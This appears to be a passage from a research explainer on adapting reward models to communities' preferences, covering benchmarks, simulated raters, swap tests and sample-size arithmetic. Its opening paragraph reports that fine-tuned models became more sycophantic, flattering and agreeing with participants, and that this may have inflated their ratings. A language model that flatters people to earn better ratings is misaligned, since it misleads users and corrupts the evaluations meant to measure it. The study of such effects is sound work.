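Fine-tuning also made the models flatter participants and agree with them more. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher on a 1-to-10 scale of sycophancy, as judged by a language model. At equal length, each point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher, so the increase could account for about 1.1 points of the fine-tuned models' gain. More specific replies could account for another 2.2 points, and a friendlier, more personal manner for 0.7. A local sample of quick choices may also reward flattery, in which case the adapted model would look better without fitting the community's values any better.

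The 1.46 points are not an estimate of what a new community would gain, because the experiment tested individuals, and both fine-tuned models had trained on those people's earlier choices. Kirk and colleagues point out that the pooled model may also have learned to adapt to people from the subjects they raise and the way they write. A community missing from the pooled data would benefit less from the pooled model, which leaves more for adaptation to gain. But a community's average preferences usually differ less from the pool's than one person's do, which leaves less to gain.

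### Why other studies report larger gains

Some benchmarks show much larger gains. LoRe beat a single shared model by ten points on PRISM. *PersRM-R1* (2025) reports accuracies of 93.8% and 94.6% on the CCAT and CMCC test sets, where an off-the-shelf reward model scored 67.8% and 69.2%. But according to Kang's summary of *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025), models that ignored who the user was often matched or beat personalised ones, both at predicting choices and in the quality of the resulting replies.

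#### New users or new communities

Part of the conflict may come from how researchers choose test users. LoRe split PRISM's participants at random, so a new British user probably had more than a hundred compatriots among the training users. A community-held-out test instead fits the source model without anyone from the target community.

Leaving the community's answers out of the pooled training data can raise or lower the measured gain. The pooled model predicts the members' choices less well, so a local correction has more errors to fix. But the shared features also miss any distinctions that only those answers could have revealed, which can reduce the gain. For example, training on some members' answers could have kept autonomy and family duty from merging into a single feature.

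Zhao and colleagues tested Group Preference Optimization on whole groups held out from training, and Cao and colleagues held out whole countries, but both studies predicted survey answers. The tests of LoRe, PReF and *PRISM-X* on chat replies did not hold out any community.

#### Simulated raters

Researchers often test personalisation on users simulated by a language model. Kirk and colleagues checked this practice by giving GPT-4o each participant's demographics and written preferences and having it repeat the experiment as that person. Overall, the simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the real users did. But they picked the same favourite as the person they were imitating in only 32.3% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. When GPT-4o instead judged the participants' own conversations, it picked the same favourite in 40.1% of trials. In that version it also ranked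 the pooled model above the individual one, reversing the small difference the study was meant to measure. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite in only 68.8% of trials.

The order in which GPT-4o read the conversations strongly affected its rankings. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first model best in 44.9% of trials and the last model best in 7.2%. It also rarely brought up abortion, immigration or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, which real participants discussed and on which communities may well differ. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Kirk and colleagues say that more advanced simulators may do better.

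#### Accurate predictions and better replies

Higher accuracy at predicting choices doesn't guarantee replies that people like more. Developers can use a reward model to steer a language model while it writes, which requires scoring unfinished replies. Rezk and colleagues tested this on three datasets and concluded that accuracy on finished replies is a very poor guide to how well a reward model will steer a language model this way.

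Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, found a related problem when they had four general reward models each pick the best of 64 replies to open-ended questions. Even the best reward model's picks were no closer to the user's reference answer than a single reply the language model wrote without selection. The 64 replies usually included a closer one, but the reward models failed to pick it.

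### A benchmark for personal fit

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate personal fit from general quality in *Personalized RewardBench*. They took 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and one that deliberately avoided it. Reward models had to pick the answer that followed the list, normally without information about the user.

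Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas, 75.94%, but it may have had an advantage in judging answers that it had written. The suitable answers were also somewhat better in general quality. Human annotators rated their helpfulness between 4.89 and 4.97 out of 5, compared with 4.30 to 4.55 for the unsuitable ones. A reward model could use that difference to pick the suitable answer without any information about the user.

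Reward models designed for personalisation mostly did worse than general ones. On questions about society and culture, Group Preference Optimization scored 67.6%, VPL 67.0% and PAL 51.5%, while a general reward model, InternLM2-7B, scored 75.0%. The test was unfair to the three personalised methods because they are designed to learn from several answers per user, and the benchmark has only one question for each. They had also been trained on a different dataset. Two of the three beat the most comparable baseline, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained from the same language model, which scored 60.9%.

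Adding the user's past questions to a general reward model's input lowered its accuracy. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above its original level, when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of what the user probably wanted. Similarly, a short description of a community's concerns may be more useful than what its members have written in the past.

Ma and colleagues say that scores on their benchmark strongly predict how good the resulting replies will be. Across six reward models, the rank correlation was 0.26 when each model picked the best of 16 replies, and 0.37 when they used it to train a language model. Both figures are higher than those for two older benchmarks. But with only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so this is weak evidence.

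### Questions on which people disagree

A good average score can also hide large errors on divisive questions. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) studied 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For each dilemma, they compared the share of forum users who found the behaviour acceptable with how often a language model did when asked repeatedly. The best single models were off by 25 percentage points on average, and a mixed group of ten models by 22. On dilemmas where users split almost evenly, these errors rose to about 34 and 30 points.

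Some of this rise is arithmetic, because a model that always gives the majority's answer makes no error when everyone agrees and is off by 50 points when people split evenly. Russo and colleagues found that the models often gave nearly the same answer every time. The models' main fault on divisive dilemmas may therefore be overconfidence, which would not show up in a test that counts only how often a model matches the majority.

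Russo and colleagues adapted the models to the forum by measuring how often its users cite values such as honesty or child welfare on each topic. They then drew many small sets of values in those proportions, and the model judged the dilemma once with each set. This reduced the average error from 22 points to 8, and from 24 to 11 on 300 new dilemmas. Drawing sets in the same way from six broad moral categories did not help, so varying the prompt was not enough by itself.

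All the dilemmas and judgments came from one English-language forum, so the study doesn't show whether another community's values would have worked just as well. The better match to people's judgments also did little to make the answers more popular. When Russo and colleagues asked 100 people to compare ordinary explanations with ones that combined several sets of values, people preferred the combined ones in only 51.6% of the comparisons.

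### Testing an adapted model on local people

A modeller with a local sample can measure the gain from adaptation directly. For a community-held-out test, the modeller first removes any answers by members of the community from the source data and fits the source model again. The rest of the test has four steps:

1. Divide the local people into five groups, keeping all of each person's answers together.
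2. Set one group aside. Use the other four to fit a local-only model, a pooled model and an adapted model, and to choose their settings.
3. Use these three models and the unchanged source model to predict the answers of the group set aside.
4. Repeat this until each group has been set aside once, and compare the four models on everybody's answers.

Splitting the answers, rather than the people, between training and test sets would make adaptation look better than it is. The models could then learn a person's habits from some of their answers and use those habits to predict the rest, which won't help with a new resident.

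A pooled model that combines 200 local answers with 100,000 from the source population will be almost identical to the source model. For a fair comparison, the modeller should also try giving the local answers extra weight when training the pooled model.

| Result on held-out people | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The adapted model beats the other three | The correction captures something about the community |
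| The pooled model does as well as the adapted one, and both beat the source model | The local answers helped, but separate parameters were unnecessary |
| The local-only model beats the adapted one | Negative transfer |
| The source, pooled and adapted models do equally well | The communities agree on these questions, or the test is too small |

If the model will steer a chat assistant, local people should also compare the assistant's replies under the adapted and pooled models, without knowing which is which. The modeller can keep the replies similar in length so that people don't choose the adapted version just because it is longer.

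### Swapping the fitted parameters

A modeller who has adapted one source model to several communities can also run a swap test, predicting one community's held-out answers with the parameters fitted to another. In the elder-care example, swapping the two communities' weights would make predictions about the flat much worse but wouldn't affect predictions about advice that differs only in cost.

If swapping the fitted parameters between communities hardly changes the predictions across a varied set of questions, those parameters contain little that is specific to each community. This can happen even when every adapted model beats the source model, for example because all the local samples trained the models to favor clearer replies. The swap should use communities that probably differ, because swapping parameters between similar communities might do little harm even if adaptation worked well.

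Ma, Zhang and Zhao ran a swap test on individual users of Amazon, Yelp and Google. They tested their own ranking model and six personalised methods, including LoRe, PReF, PAL and VPL. Each had to pick, from 64 candidates, the best explanation of why a product or place would suit a user. The personalised methods learned about each user from up to eight past interactions. The score, ROUGE-L, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of an explanation's wording matches, in the same order, what the user wrote.

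Giving each user another user's parameters or examples changed every trained method's score by at most 0.0008. The differences between methods were much larger. On the Amazon data, for instance, LoRe scored 0.250 and Group Preference Optimization 0.269. Since the swap barely changed the scores, this difference can't have come from what the methods had learned about each user. Some methods were evidently better at recognising a good explanation for any user.

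Ma, Zhang and Zhao explain that the language model had already read the user's profile when it wrote the 64 candidates, so personalising the choice among them could add little. Another possible reason is that the training labels, which came from overlap in wording rather than from users' choices, contained little information about what users preferred. Swapping parameters between communities could have a larger effect, especially if the candidate replies were not written with the community in mind.

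### How many local answers a test needs

Small tests can't reliably detect small gains. Suppose only the adapted model is right on 9% of the test comparisons and only the pooled model is right on 6%. On the other 85%, both are right or both are wrong, which doesn't help to tell which is better. The adapted model is then 3 points more accurate. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, the number of comparisons needed is about

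n = (1.96√q + 0.84√(q − g²))² / g²

where q is the share of comparisons on which exactly one model is right, here 0.15, and g is the gain in accuracy, here 0.03. The answer is about 1,300 comparisons. The table gives the number for other gains, with q still at 0.15.

| Gain in accuracy | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,900 |
| 3 points | 1,300 |
| 5 points | 470 |
| 8 points | 180 |

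With 200 comparisons, the chance of detecting a 3-point gain is only about 20%, so finding no significant difference is very weak evidence that adaptation doesn't help.

These figures assume that both models are tested on the same comparisons. If they were tested on different comparisons and had accuracies of 65% and 68%, each would need about 3,900 comparisons. *Personalized RewardBench* has between 767 and 1,074 pairs per subject area, and even with that many, the 95% interval for a single model's accuracy is about 3 points either way.

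The 1,300 comparisons are enough only if they are also independent. If each person answers ten, and the difference between the two models' correctness has a correlation of 0.05 among one person's answers, the test needs about 1,900 comparisons from 190 people.

Detecting a gain from adaptation can take far fewer answers when comparing predicted probabilities than when comparing accuracy. Suppose 80% of a community prefers one option, the pooled model predicts 55% and the adapted model predicts 80%. Both models pick the same option, so they have the same accuracy however many people answer. But the adapted model assigns higher probability, on average, to the answers people give, and about 90 answers to questions like this would give an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

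A developer who serves many communities can combine test results across them. Suppose 20 communities supply 200 comparisons each, and the true gain from adaptation varies between communities with a standard deviation of 4 points. The average gain then has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the developer would have a good chance of detecting an average gain of 3 points. But that wouldn't show that adaptation helps in any particular community. If the true gains are normally distributed around 3 points, adaptation would make predictions less accurate in nearly a quarter of communities.
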